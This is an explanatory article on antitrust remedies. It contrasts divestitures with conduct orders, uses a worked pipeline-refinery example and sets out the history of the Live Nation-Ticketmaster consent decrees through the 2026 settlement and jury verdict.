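# Structural and behavioral remedies: breakups, conduct orders and the need for continuing monitoring

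## What is the difference between a structural and a behavioral remedy?

In competition law, a remedy is a measure that a court or public authority imposes on a firm, or accepts from it, to end a breach of the law or to prevent harm to competition. A structural remedy changes who owns or controls assets, usually through divestiture, the forced sale of a business or of selected assets. A breakup is a divestiture large enough to divide the company. A behavioral remedy, or conduct remedy, leaves ownership unchanged and requires or forbids particular conduct. Phillips (2019) drew much the same distinction in *We Need to Talk*, a speech he gave as a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Ownership is the simplest test and works in most cases, but the economists Maier-Rigaud and Loertscher (2020) point out in *Structural vs. Behavioral Remedies* that there is no generally accepted definition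 of a structural remedy.

### A pipeline and a refinery

Suppose a company owns the only pipeline that brings crude oil to a region, and also owns one of the refineries that depend on it. The company can charge rival refiners more to carry their oil, deliver it late, or tell them that the line is full, and its own refinery will pick up the customers they lose.

Suppose a court finds that the company has done this and broken the law. The court can order a divestiture, a structural remedy in which the company sells either the refinery or the pipeline. Or it can impose a behavioral remedy, letting the company keep both but ordering it to carry rivals' oil on the same terms as its own.

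Another possibility is functional separation, in which the company keeps both businesses but must run them as distinct units, under rules on staff, data and access. The pipeline unit, for instance, would have its own managers and could not pass rivals' shipping schedules to the refinery unit. By the test of ownership, this is a behavioral remedy because the same shareholders still collect the profits from both units, even though the organization chart looks like that of a breakup.

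A hybrid remedy combines structural and behavioral elements. The court could order the company to sell the refinery and to provide the buyer with technical staff and laboratory services for two years, until the buyer has its own.

A legislature can also impose structural separation, a rule that bars one owner from holding two kinds of business whether or not it has broken the law. A statute that kept pipeline owners out of refining would apply to this company and to a pipeline owner that had always treated its customers fairly.

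Many cases end in a settlement. If a court enters the settlement as an order, it becomes a consent decree, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. A consent decree can contain a divestiture, conduct duties or both. A monitor, called a monitoring trustee in the EU, is an independent person or body that the court or authority appoints to check that the firm obeys. A monitor for the pipeline might compare waiting times for rivals' shipments with those for the company's own refinery.

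### Motive and checking

The labels "structural" and "behavioral" describe what an order does to the firm, but not whether the remedy removes the firm's motive to misbehave or whether somebody has to check on the firm repeatedly.

In *An Economist's Thoughts on Behavioral Remedies in Merger Enforcement*, Pittman (2020), who directed economic research at the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), argues that after a divestiture the authorities can rely on each firm's ordinary pursuit of profit to maintain competition. A behavioral remedy requires a firm to act in ways it may not find profitable, such as supplying a competitor, so an agency or a court generally has to keep monitoring the firm.

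Once the pipeline company has sold the refinery, it earns money only from carriage, and it earns the same from any refiner's barrel. Under an equal-terms order, it still owns a refinery that gains whenever a rival runs short of crude, so the company benefits from any delay to a rival's shipments that nobody notices. Even after a sale, the pipeline remains a monopoly, and its owner can still charge all refiners a high price. In American law, as Phillips notes, a monopoly price is not in itself a violation.

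| Measure | Motive to disadvantage rival refiners | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Divestiture of the refinery | Gone, if the buyer is independent | Until the sale closes, and for any ban on buying the refinery back |
| Structural separation by statute | Gone | Of ownership only |
| Functional separation | Remains with the owner; weaker for managers whose pay depends on their own unit | Continuous, of staff, data and access |
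| Equal-terms order | Unchanged | Continuous, of prices and service |
| Hybrid: sale plus temporary services | Largely gone, though the company may skimp on the services | Heavy at first, ending with the services |

Some behavioral remedies are easy to check even though they leave the company's motive unchanged. If an order requires the pipeline company to delete an exclusivity clause from its standard contract, for example, anyone with a copy of the contract can see whether it complied. Marty (2025) places behavioral remedies on a continuum, from rule-based injunctions to adaptive duties that resemble the regulation of a whole sector.

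Orders to supply on equal terms tend toward the regulatory end of the spectrum. Pittman describes a condition of the merger between Comcast, a cable distributor, and NBCU, a programmer, that required the merged firm to supply online video providers on terms "economically equivalent" to those it gave cable and satellite distributors. The decree allowed adjustments for differences such as advertising revenue, legal rights and minimum subscriber numbers, so someone has to work out what is equivalent for each contract.

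Duties to grant access are the hardest remedies to classify. Maier-Rigaud and Loertscher give them a category of their own because the authorities disagree about them. The European Commission's notice on merger remedies discusses access under "other remedies" but elsewhere treats access to key infrastructure as structural, while the British competition authority considers access remedies behavioral. Usually the firm signs a lease, licence or supply agreement and keeps the asset, so the duty is behavioral if the test is whether ownership changes. One exception was the merger of US Airways and American Airlines, where a new entrant that had used certain airport slots appropriately for a set period would in effect have acquired them.

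### Why most packages mix the two

Few real settlements match a single row of the table. In *What Past Agency Actions Say About Complexity in Merger Remedies*, Emch, Jeitschko and Zhou (2018) reviewed all the merger remedies that the US DOJ and FTC imposed in 2008–2009 and 2016–2017. In their view, most remedies combine structural and behavioral elements, and the behavioral parts of structural remedies have, if anything, become more common.

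A buyer of part of a business often cannot run it on the first day. The seller may have to supply key inputs until the buyer finds its own suppliers, or manufacture the product until the buyer has a plant and the necessary approvals. It may also have to hand over know-how and let employees leave to join the buyer without interference. Each of these duties raises some of the same problems of definition and monitoring as a purely behavioral remedy. With few exceptions, the decrees in the review expired after ten years, and the agencies typically required some form of compliance reporting during that time.

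Emch and colleagues therefore suggest that a remedy's complexity is a better predictor of whether it will work than whether it is structural or behavioral. Their example of a simple remedy is from Regal Cinema's purchase of Consolidated Theaters in 2009, where the DOJ required the sale of four cinemas in North Carolina and hardly anything else. The proposed merger of the oilfield service companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes is at the other end. The DOJ's complaint listed 23 distinct but linked markets in which it expected harm, and the head of its Antitrust Division responded to the companies' proposed divestitures by calling the deal "unfixable".

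The behavioral part of a remedy package can serve different purposes. When Bayer bought Monsanto, BASF acquired the businesses that Bayer had to give up, and the settlement supported the sale with transition services and interim supply. Pittman records that these duties had time limits so that BASF would become fully independent as soon as practicable. When Vodafone took over Mannesmann in 2000, the European Commission required both a divestiture and a much more open-ended duty. The merged group had to give other mobile operators access to its network without discrimination in price or quality, and the Commission even prescribed the accounting method for the group's internal price.

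The 1984 breakup of the telephone company AT&T also included a behavioral remedy. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, and the decree required those companies to make their switching facilities equally accessible to all long-distance providers, as Phillips recounts. Equal access was probably easier to impose on them than it would have been on AT&T, because they no longer shared an owner with AT&T's long-distance business and so had lost the main reason to favor one provider.

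European practice is similar. Maier-Rigaud and Loertscher classified 309 Commission decisions from November 2004 to December 2018 and had to count some under several types. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* describes a separate classification, covering 108 antitrust decisions, that needed a mixed class as well as behavioral and structural ones.

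### Violations, mergers and statutes

The same refinery sale can have three different legal origins, and the origin affects what the authorities must prove and how disruptive the sale is.

If the pipeline company is only proposing to buy the refinery, the authority considers possible future harm and can make its approval conditional on a sale. The two businesses still have separate staff, accounts and contracts, so a structural condition keeps the market roughly as it was. If the company has owned both for decades, a court that orders a breakup has to divide an integrated organization. Phillips writes that a structural remedy preserves the structure of the market in merger cases and disrupts it in conduct cases. The government must also prove more in a conduct case. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on monopolies, it has to show both monopoly power and anticompetitive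 conduct before any remedy is available.

A separation statute requires no such proof against any particular firm. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, for example, separated American commercial banking from investment banking. Such a law is not strictly a remedy, since there may be no wrong to put right. Governments face the same choice as in the pipeline example, but for an entire industry, when they open a state-owned or regulated monopoly to competition. Pittman describes this debate over railways, electricity and telecommunications, where policymakers must decide whether the owner of the track or the wires may also compete in the services that run over them. Some favor vertical separation, which bars a firm from owning both stages, while others favor third-party access, which lets the owner compete but requires it to serve its rivals.

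### Where the law starts

The best-known judicial statement in favor of divestiture comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1961). The chemical company du Pont had bought 23 percent of General Motors' stock between 1917 and 1919, and later supplied most of the carmaker's paints and finishes. The Court had already held that the purchase violated section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions that tend to create a monopoly, so only the remedy remained to be decided. The trial court, worried about taxes and share prices, had let du Pont keep the stock but not vote it. Most of the votes would pass to du Pont's own shareholders, and injunctions would forbid shared directors and favored trade between the two companies.

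The justices rejected this four to three and ordered du Pont to dispose of all the stock within ten years. The majority wrote that divestiture is "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure."

The majority reasoned that a motive for improper influence would remain and that the injunctions would be hard to enforce. Du Pont's shareholders would have voted more than 40 million General Motors shares, and they stood to gain if General Motors favored du Pont. Du Pont could also sell the stock, which gave it something to bargain with, and a sale would presumably restore the stock's voting rights. To enforce the injunctions, the government would have had to bring contempt proceedings and prove each breach, which might take years, and no injunction could list in advance every form of improper influence. The majority added that a court may consider hardship when choosing among effective remedies,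 but not as a reason to accept an ineffective one.

The famous sentence applies less widely than its wording suggests. It concerned stock, which an owner can sell or distribute without dismantling a factory. *Divestiture of Illegally Held Assets*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review, calls the sentence an oversimplification for cases in which the two firms have already combined their assets.

American and European merger authorities now usually prefer structural remedies. Pittman counted this preference in 2020 among the broadly accepted lessons of American practice, with exceptions mainly for vertical mergers, which join firms at different stages of supply, and for markets that depend on intellectual property. The European Commission's notice on merger remedies says that promises about future behavior are acceptable "only exceptionally in very specific circumstances." Its investigations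 in 2025 confirmed the preference, according to MLex's *Behavioral remedies remain out of fashion at EU merger watchdog* (2025). In a case that year that recalls du Pont, the technology investor Prosus wanted to buy the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway while it held 27.4 percent of a competitor, Delivery Hero. The Commission made a substantial cut in that stake a condition of approval, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*.

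For other antitrust violations, the starting point is nearly the reverse. Phillips, who was arguing against casual calls for breakups, says American agencies and courts almost always seek behavioral remedies against a monopolist's conduct. He cites Judge Richard Posner's figures, which show that fewer than 20 percent of the single-firm monopolization cases the government brought between 1890 and 1999 led to substantial divestiture. The share falls below 10 percent when merger cases are excluded.

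In the EU, *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (consolidated text of 2009) ranks behavioral remedies ahead of structural ones. Article 7 allows the Commission to impose a structural remedy only where no equally effective behavioral remedy exists, or where the equally effective behavioral remedy would burden the firm more. Under Article 9, the Commission can instead make a firm's proposed commitments binding, and it can reopen the case if the firm breaks them. Law360's *Key Findings From EU Report on Antitrust Remedies* reports that researchers have called for a rethink of the ranking in Article 7.

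The ranking's importance is open to dispute. Maier-Rigaud and Loertscher argue that convoluted drafting merely creates the impression of a ranking. They read Article 7 as putting effectiveness before burden, so that a more effective structural remedy would always prevail. That may be logically right, but a sale usually burdens a firm more than a conduct duty does, so a behavioral remedy will prevail whenever the Commission believes that the two would work equally well. Under the regulation's preamble, a structural remedy is also proportionate only where the firm's very structure creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated infringement.

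The same two economists find it surprising that the Commission relies on structural remedies in merger cases and behavioral ones in other cases, because the theory of how competition is harmed is often identical. One explanation is the disruption that Phillips describes. That explanation is weaker when a firm recently bought the business that it now favors and the two are not yet integrated.

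## Why does a conduct order need continuing supervision?

A conduct order forbids a firm to do something that would still earn it money. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001) describes behavioral policies as restricting a firm's ability to shut out rivals without removing its incentive to do so. The pipeline company still has that incentive under an equal-terms order.

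In *Behavioral Merger Remedies*, the economists Kwoka and Moss developed this point into a general case against conduct orders in mergers. They wrote the white paper for the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, after the DOJ dropped its stated preference for structural remedies from its merger guidance in 2011. They find it paradoxical to let a merger create an incentive and then require the merged firm to ignore it. Because the firm has to "leave money on the table" every day, they expect it to test the order's limits and look for other ways to achieve the same result.

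### How a firm can get around an order

The supervisor knows less than the firm. When a rival's shipment arrives four days late, the pipeline company knows whether a pump failed or a manager gave the slot to its own refinery, while the agency has only the company's explanation and perhaps some emails. Kwoka and Moss point out that neither the agency nor its monitor attends the meetings where managers make these decisions, so the agency tends to defer to the firm's account. They compare this to electricity markets, where the rules usually forbid generators to withhold supply to drive up the price, but an outsider often cannot tell withholding from an ordinary shutdown. The difficulty is greater when a breach depends on the firm's purpose, as in the Ticketmaster–Live Nation order, which defined retaliation as treating a venue worse "for the purpose of punishing or disciplining" it.

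A longer list of forbidden acts helps only up to a point, because its drafters have to foresee, years ahead, every way of disadvantaging a rival in a business that the company understands better than they do. If the order covers tariffs and waiting times, the company can still schedule maintenance for a rival's busiest month or take a year to approve a new connection. General wording such as "commercially reasonable" covers more acts, but the parties can argue about what it means. Kwoka and Moss observe that even a monopoly price might count as commercially reasonable for a firm with market power.

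Standards that look precise can be just as hard to apply. An article on the economics blog ProMarket examined AT&T's proposal to buy Time Warner, whose programs AT&T's competitors also needed. AT&T offered to let an arbitrator settle disputes over the programs' market value. To find an undistorted price, the arbitrator would need a buyer that did not compete with AT&T, but hardly any existed because AT&T sold satellite television and mobile service nationwide. Finding such a price had been easier in the Comcast–NBCU merger because most other cable systems served areas where Comcast had no network, so Comcast had little reason to distort the price they paid.

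Agencies use complaints to try to catch what they cannot see themselves. The firm's rivals and customers notice bad service first, but they also depend on the firm. A refiner that reports a pipeline company still has to ship its crude through that company's pipeline. Kwoka and Moss expect fear of retaliation, the expense of arbitration and private deals between the firm and its rivals to keep complaints down. An agency that receives no complaints therefore cannot tell whether the firm is obeying the order or its customers are afraid to complain.

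### Lower quality instead of a higher price

Price is the easiest term to supervise, because anyone can compare two tariffs. The OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities for Competition* (2001) quotes an FTC warning that the owner of an electricity network might discriminate through "a subtle reduction in quality of service", which would be harder to identify and measure than an outright refusal. Utility regulators have met a related problem with price caps, where a firm may charge the permitted price but let quality decline to raise its profit.

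*The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist* (Economides, 1998) explains why a firm would discriminate against rivals that buy from it. In the model, a monopolist sells an input at one price to several competing firms, one of which it owns. It can raise the other firms' costs through delays or poor quality, though it collects nothing from those added costs. The industry then produces less, so the monopolist sells less of the input. But its own firm sells more, at a higher price, and Economides proves that in the model this gain always exceeds the loss.

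His formulas can be applied to the pipeline with invented numbers. Suppose carrying a barrel costs the company $10 and the order fixes the tariff at $25 for both the company's own refinery and its single rival. The example ignores all other costs. Buyers would take 100,000 barrels of fuel a day if it were free, and 1,000 fewer for each dollar added to the price.

| Extra cost imposed on the rival, per barrel | Own refinery's daily output | Rival's daily output | Fuel price | Company's daily profit |
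|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35,000 barrels | 20,000 barrels | $45 | $1.525 million |
| $15 | 40,000 barrels | 10,000 barrels | $50 | $1.750 million |
| $30 | 45,000 barrels | 0 | $55 | $2.025 million |

The company's profit rises until the rival closes, while the tariff stays at $25. An inspector who checked only the tariff would find full compliance. If the company sold its refinery, every barrel lost to a delay would cost it $15.

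Other models show that the incentive to sabotage rivals depends on market conditions. Economides took the input price as given. Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, compared markets with and without a binding limit on that price and found the incentive only in markets with the limit. A likely explanation is that a monopolist free to set its price can profit by charging more for the input, so it has less reason to degrade it. If so, an order that caps the price may itself create the motive to lower the input's quality.

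The incentive to sabotage rivals also depends on how firms compete. According to Mandy and Sappington (2007), in *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries*, raising rivals' costs is typically profitable whether firms compete on quantity or price, while making rivals' products less attractive is often profitable only when they compete on quantity. *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg* treats the incentive as ambiguous in theory but, based on American telecommunications data, likely unless something counteracts it. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that discrimination occurs in every industry or rule it out by reading the tariff.

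### Regulation by another name

Kwoka and Moss argue that behavioral remedies are a form of utility regulation. Both let a firm with market power keep its structure, impose operating rules on it, and rely on officials to see that it follows them. Economists have documented for decades how regulated firms exploit their better information and adapt to the rules. Kwoka and Moss see no reason to expect better results from an antitrust agency. A regulator intervenes in advance and collects information continuously, while an antitrust agency normally investigates a particular case, decides whether the conduct was lawful and moves on.

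Supervision also takes money and attention. The US energy and communications regulators each spent close to 15 percent of their 2010 budgets on oversight and enforcement, according to Kwoka and Moss. An antitrust agency would probably have to take the money from its other cases. Its lawyers build their careers on litigation and gain little from compliance work, while the firm can justify spending heavily to soften an order that limits its profits. The judge in the Comcast–NBCU case recorded that the government had admitted in open court, "We can't enforce this decree." The decree left disputes with online video distributors to arbitration.

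Makan Delrahim, who headed the DOJ's Antitrust Division, adopted this criticism in a November 2017 speech, published as *Assistant Attorney General Makan Delrahim Delivers Keynote Address*. He objected partly on principle, because he regarded antitrust as law enforcement that spares the economy from regulation. His practical objection was that the Division had found it onerous to gather information when it investigated several possible breaches of behavioral decrees. He said it had only "a limited window into the day-to-day operations of business" and often lacked the skills and tools to monitor commitments such as non-discrimination. According to ProMarket's summary, he claimed that the Division is not structurally organized for continuing oversight, especially in fast-moving matters such as pricing.

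Delrahim argued that a short behavioral decree only postpones the harm, while an indefinite one turns law enforcers into full-time regulators. He preferred to require a divestiture or block the merger. He would accept a behavioral remedy only if an unlawful vertical merger brought significant efficiencies that the firms could not achieve another way, and the remedy would completely cure the harm.

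Some of these weaknesses come from how the agency was set up, which Delrahim began to change. Contempt normally requires clear and convincing evidence, so the Division began writing a lower standard of proof into new decrees. McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Continues Its Intense Focus on Decree Compliance*, a law firm's client note, reports that he also announced an Office of Decree Enforcement, a central unit that the Division had lacked. A specialist office can build skills and keep records, but it still has to learn from the pipeline company why a shipment was late.

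### When does a penalty deter?

Suppose that favoring its own refinery earns the pipeline company $10 million a year. The agency has a 20% chance of proving a breach, and a proven breach costs the company $30 million. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million, which is less than the gain, so a company that cares only about money will break the order.

Suppose the court now appoints a monitor at a cost of $2 million a year, and the probability of proof rises to 0.4. The expected penalty becomes $12 million, so the company does better by obeying. When the monitor leaves, the probability falls back to 0.2 and the breach becomes profitable again, because the monitor raised the chance of being caught without changing the company's motive.

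A court can also close the gap by raising the probability of proof or the penalty. With a penalty of $30 million, deterrence requires a probability of proof above one third, and a lower standard of proof might supply part of the increase. If the probability is 0.2, the penalty must exceed $50 million. These figures assume that the agency discovers a breach within the year. A company that can discriminate for three years before anyone proves it earns $30 million in that time, so the penalty must be correspondingly larger.

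### What an order and a separation cost over time

Even a deterred company can continue acts the order does not cover. Suppose these cause $6 million of harm a year. The order then costs the public $8 million a year for as long as it lasts, including $2 million for the monitor. Separation costs $40 million once to divide staff, systems and contracts, and then $3 million a year in lost efficiency, because two firms duplicate some work and coordinate less well.

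| Cumulative cost | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order with a monitor | $32 million | $64 million | $96 million |
| Separation, losing $3 million of efficiency a year | $52 million | $64 million | $76 million |
| Separation, losing $8 million of efficiency a year | $72 million | $104 million | $136 million |

Separation saves $5 million a year compared with the order, so it recovers its initial cost of $40 million in eight years. Discounting future costs at 5 percent a year extends this to between ten and eleven years. If separation loses $8 million or more of efficiency a year, it never recovers its initial cost.

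In the Hudson Institute's *US Antitrust Policy*, the transcript of a think-tank discussion, Delrahim says that American consent decrees since 1979 have had terms of about ten years or less. Over such a period, the two remedies in the example cost nearly the same. But once the order expires, the company is free to favor its refinery again, unless a competing pipeline has appeared by then, whereas the separation continues. A comparison that stops at year ten therefore makes the order look better than it is.

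The $6 million estimate of harm from acts the order doesn't cover is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody listed those acts and perhaps nobody noticed them. Separation would take 20 years to pay for itself if the true figure is $3 million, and four years if it is $11 million.

The efficiency figure is also hard to interpret, because the owner may keep the savings from joint ownership. Sappington (2006), in *On the Merits of Vertical Divestiture*, modeled an integrated supplier that can commit a limited amount of sabotage without detection. He found that separation can benefit consumers even if it sacrifices large savings and prevents only a little sabotage. This happens when retailers compete hard on price and the independent ones have similar costs, because the retail price then seldom reflects the integrated firm's savings but still rises with sabotage. Integration can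 still produce the larger total benefit when profits are counted along with consumers' gains, so the choice depends partly on whose gains a court is supposed to protect.

### The case for keeping the businesses together

Joint ownership can lower prices by removing double marginalization, in which two firms add successive profit margins to the same product, each without counting the sales that the other loses. Suppose the pipeline in the earlier example has the same demand and the same $10 cost, but serves a single refinery and has no limit on its tariff. If one company owns both, it maximizes its profit by selling 45,000 barrels a day at $55. If the owners are separate, the pipeline's most profitable tariff is $55. The refinery treats this as its cost, adds its own margin and charges $77.50. Sales fall to 22,500 barrels a day, and the two firms together earn about $1.5 million a day instead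 of $2 million.

Competition between refineries and a capped tariff reduce this effect but do not eliminate it. In the earlier case of two refineries and a $25 tariff, the company's own refinery counts carriage at its true cost of $10, and the price of fuel is $45 if the rival gets equal service. After a sale, both refineries face a carriage cost of $25, and the price rises to $50. Under joint ownership, the price also reaches $50 if the company's delays cost the rival $15 a barrel. So if supervision can keep the cost of discrimination to the rival below $15 a barrel, fuel buyers are better off with the order than with the breakup, before counting the cost of supervision.

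*Excess entry, vertical integration, and welfare* (Kuhn and Vives, 1999) gives conditions under which an input monopolist's move into the downstream market leaves everyone better off. This tends to happen where too many firms would otherwise enter that market. Kwoka and Moss themselves accept that behavioral remedies may suit vertical mergers with large efficiencies, as long as an order can separate those benefits from the anticompetitive conduct.

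Unequal treatment can also be efficient. Inderst and Valletti (2006), in *Price Discrimination in Input Markets*, show that a supplier allowed to discriminate may charge more efficient buyers less, and that a uniform price could weaken buyers' incentive to cut their costs. Herweg and Mueller (2011), in *Price Discrimination in Input Markets*, report that earlier theorists broadly agreed that banning price discrimination reduces welfare when suppliers can use contracts such as quantity discounts. Pittman likewise warns that non-discrimination rules can create perverse incentives. For instance, the pipeline company may stop offering discounts if it has to extend each one to all refiners.

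These findings are about price and do not justify delays that raise a rival's costs without saving anyone money. But they make supervision harder, because a monitor who finds that two refiners received different terms still has to work out whether the difference reflects volume, cost or favoritism.

Finally, a court can revise an order more easily than it can undo a sale. In *Hearings on Single-Firm Conduct*, a presentation to the DOJ and FTC, the economist Joskow (2007) warned that mistakes in a breakup "cannot be remedied" and that the market might return to monopoly anyway. He considered evasion the biggest problem with conduct orders in monopolization cases, but thought their costs were low compared with the uncertain results of divestiture. Technology can also turn a monopoly activity into a competitive one, and the OECD acknowledges in its recommendation that redrawing firms' boundaries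 each time this happens would be costly.

Kwoka and Moss consider the flexibility of conduct orders a weakness. An agency's leaders change while an order is in force, and their successors may read it differently or lack the means to enforce it. The firm has a lasting reason to seek looser terms. After the AT&T breakup, the local telephone companies spent years trying to relax the decree's limits on which businesses they could enter.

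## How have conduct orders decayed in practice?

A conduct order can lose its effect in four ways. The firm can breach it. The firm can also circumvent it, following the wording but achieving the same result as a breach by other means, sometimes by reading a disputed term narrowly. The order can become obsolete when the market changes so much that the conduct it covers no longer matters. Finally, it can expire while the firm still has the power and motive that led to the order.

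These routes to decay overlap. If an agency takes years to discover a breach, the order may have nearly expired by then. Renewing an old order may preserve rules for a business that has since changed.

### Live Nation and the ban on retaliation

In 2009 Live Nation was the largest concert promoter in the United States, and Ticketmaster was the largest seller of tickets for major concert venues. A promoter contracts with the artist, bears the financial risk of the show and often chooses the venue. The ticketing company typically signs an exclusive contract with the venue and earns a fee on each ticket. Arenas depend heavily on income from live events, so a company that owned both businesses could pressure an arena to use Ticketmaster by threatening to take its concerts elsewhere.

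The DOJ concluded that Ticketmaster's merger with Live Nation would probably harm competition in ticketing, but allowed it on conditions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2010) combined structural and behavioral remedies. Ticketmaster had to license its ticketing software to AEG, a competing promoter and venue owner, and sell Paciolan, a smaller ticketing business. For ten years, the merged company could not retaliate against a venue for using another ticketing company, or require a venue to reject other ticketing companies in order to host its concerts.

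The judgment also let Live Nation continue to bundle its services and decide which business to pursue. If it stopped bringing shows to a venue where it had historically promoted similar ones, that alone could not establish a violation or even create a presumption of one. Promoters move concerts for many innocent reasons, but the rule meant that the DOJ generally needed evidence of the company's purpose, such as a threat that someone at the venue had heard and was willing to report.

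The judgment provided for a trustee to sell Paciolan if the company missed its deadline, but not for a monitor to oversee the conduct rules. The DOJ could still inspect records, interview employees and demand written reports.

### Six venues

Nearly ten years later, the Justice Department's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) alleged repeated violations since 2012, the latest known in March 2019. It described threats or retaliation involving six venues, left unnamed to protect those that had provided evidence.

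In 2017, Venue A invited bids for a two-year ticketing contract. It had asked only about ticketing, but the Live Nation promoter who decided where to place concerts in the region attended the meeting and threatened to withhold them from the venue. The venue chose a competitor that offered better financial terms. Live Nation, which had expected to book three or four shows a year there, booked none the following year.

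A Ticketmaster vice president told Venue B that if it switched to a competitor, "you won't see any Live Nation shows." Live Nation and the venue had been discussing bookings about once a week, but Live Nation stopped calling when the venue chose a competitor. A month later, the venue signed with Ticketmaster for unrelated reasons, and concert preparations resumed immediately.

At Venue D, the threat worked without Live Nation having to withdraw anything. The venue had a competitive bid from another ticketing company but renewed with Ticketmaster because it considered the risk too great. Booking records would show nothing unusual in such a case.

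A fall in bookings is weaker evidence by itself. Live Nation's shows at Venue E dropped by an average of almost 50 percent between 2011 and 2015, but changes in tours and local competition could also affect bookings over four years. The DOJ based its case there on both the drop and repeated threats from two executives. Live Nation denied all the allegations, and because it agreed to change the decree, no judge tested the evidence in a contested hearing.

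According to the DOJ, Live Nation also disputed that the decree covered concerts themselves. The original text defined the "provision of live entertainment events" as the services needed to plan, promote and market a concert. On the company's reading, a ban written to stop it from withholding concerts might not have covered them. The DOJ said the text was clear but rewrote it. The new version covered the concerts, made a threat over even one of them a violation, and no longer required the government to identify which shows the company had withheld.

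### A second decree and a second suit

The amended decree, which the court entered in January 2020, extended the conduct rules to December 31, 2025, and added an independent monitor and a penalty of $1 million per violation. Live Nation had to send every venue a copy of the decree when ticketing negotiations began, with a letter encouraging the venue to report violations to the DOJ. Because evidence might surface late, the government could also bring an action over earlier breaches for four years after the decree expired.

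The DOJ justified the extension of five and a half years by noting that most ticketing contracts ran for three to five years, so nearly every venue would get at least one negotiation without coercion. That reasoning implies that the first decade had not reliably given venues even one such negotiation.

Delrahim objected to behavioral decrees, but he led the Antitrust Division when it extended the Live Nation decree. In the Justice Department's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020), he said that Live Nation "broke the promises they made to the court and the American people."

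In May 2024 the DOJ and a group of states sued to break up Live Nation. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Sues to Break Up Live Nation, Ticketmaster ‘Monopoly’*, they said that the 2010 decree had "failed to restrain" the company from violating other antitrust laws and had addressed a different claim. The 2010 case was about a merger, and the decree's conduct rules dealt mainly with threats and retaliation. The new suit alleged monopolization, including through long exclusive ticketing contracts, which the decree had not limited. Such contracts can keep competitors out of an arena for years without any threats.

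In its comments to the DOJ on the later settlement, AEG (2026) argues that pressure on venues can work without a threat, because an arena manager knows who controls the concerts and can guess what may happen if the arena changes ticketing companies. AEG cites trial testimony that Live Nation's shows at the Barclays Center in Brooklyn declined after the arena moved to SeatGeek, a Ticketmaster competitor, and returned when the arena went back to Ticketmaster. SeatGeek offered venues "retaliation insurance." Since the merger, AEG's own ticketing company, AXS, has not won a contract at any arena outside AEG's group that hosts a team in the top American basketball or hockey leagues.

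AEG would gain from a breakup, and a ticketing company can lose bids for many reasons. But AEG is right that any ban on retaliation has a limit. If a venue stays with Ticketmaster out of a fear that nobody at Live Nation has encouraged, Live Nation has done nothing a court could punish, though the effect on competitors is the same as if it had threatened the venue.

### The settlement of March 2026

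The 2024 case went to trial in New York in March 2026. *Jury finds Live Nation and Ticketmaster operated as a monopoly* (Scannell, 2026) reports that the DOJ settled during the second week, surprising even the judge. The DOJ had sued for a breakup but agreed to a new version of the old remedy before the jury could decide. A few weeks before the settlement, the DOJ's leadership had pushed out the head of the Antitrust Division, Gail Slater. Kwoka and Moss had warned about such changes of leadership.

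Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, and the decree would run for another eight years. The company would also pay $280 million into a fund for states' claims and cap service fees at 15 percent at its own amphitheaters, according to Houghton (2026), *Live Nation Legal Tracker*. Houghton reports that Live Nation must sell 13 venues, but MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026) describes the assets as exclusive booking agreements with 13 amphitheaters. By MLex's account, Live Nation would give up the right to control bookings but would not sell any buildings.

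| | 2010 decree | 2020 amendment | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Ten years | To the end of 2025 | Eight more years |
| Conduct monitor | None | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed penalty per violation | None | $1 million | $5 million |
| Exclusive ticketing contracts | No limit | No new limit | New ones limited to four years |

The DOJ has called the deal a "win-win for everybody," according to WTOP News' *What to know about the Live Nation verdict* (2026). In its formal defense, which Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* summarizes, the DOJ argues that the settlement frees artists and venues much faster than any remedy the states could win. That argument has some force, because Houghton expects appeals to delay a breakup order into 2028. Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation’s DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers* (2026) similarly favors guaranteed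 changes, regular reports from a monitor and a $5 million penalty per violation over years of litigation.

Live Nation Entertainment (2026) said the DOJ's allegations had always been without merit and that it was settling without admitting wrongdoing. It also said it was pleased with an agreement that gives other promoters more access.

Critics doubt that this faster remedy will work. AEG calculates that the proposal would open about 170 more events a year to competing ticketing companies, out of about 7,500 at major venues. An arena whose exclusive contract has no more than four years left could use a competitor for one event a year, and Ticketmaster could follow each four-year contract with another. Live Nation could also defend a booking decision by citing projected demand, production requirements or its view of a ticketing company's capabilities. AEG thinks these exceptions are easy to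 invoke and hard to disprove.

The proposal also requires an "open distribution" system through which competitors could sell tickets. According to AEG, the system would run on Ticketmaster's own software. Ticketmaster could refuse competitors it considered unable to serve major venues and charge others a fee to connect. This would give the monitor more to supervise, since it would have to review the refusals and approve the fee.

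The $5 million penalty may also be too small. The National Independent Venue Association (2026) estimates that it equals about 1.7 hours of Live Nation's revenue. If the chance of proving a breach is one in five, as in the pipeline example, the penalty deters only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company. An exclusive contract with a large arena is probably worth more than that.

### The jury's verdict and the pending trial

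Most of the states in the case refused to settle and continued the trial. On April 15, 2026, the jury found for them on all their federal and state claims (Paul, Weiss, *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*, 2026). The jury found that Live Nation and Ticketmaster had unlawfully monopolized the markets for large amphitheaters and for ticketing services at major venues, and had tied artists' access to those amphitheaters to Live Nation's promotion services.

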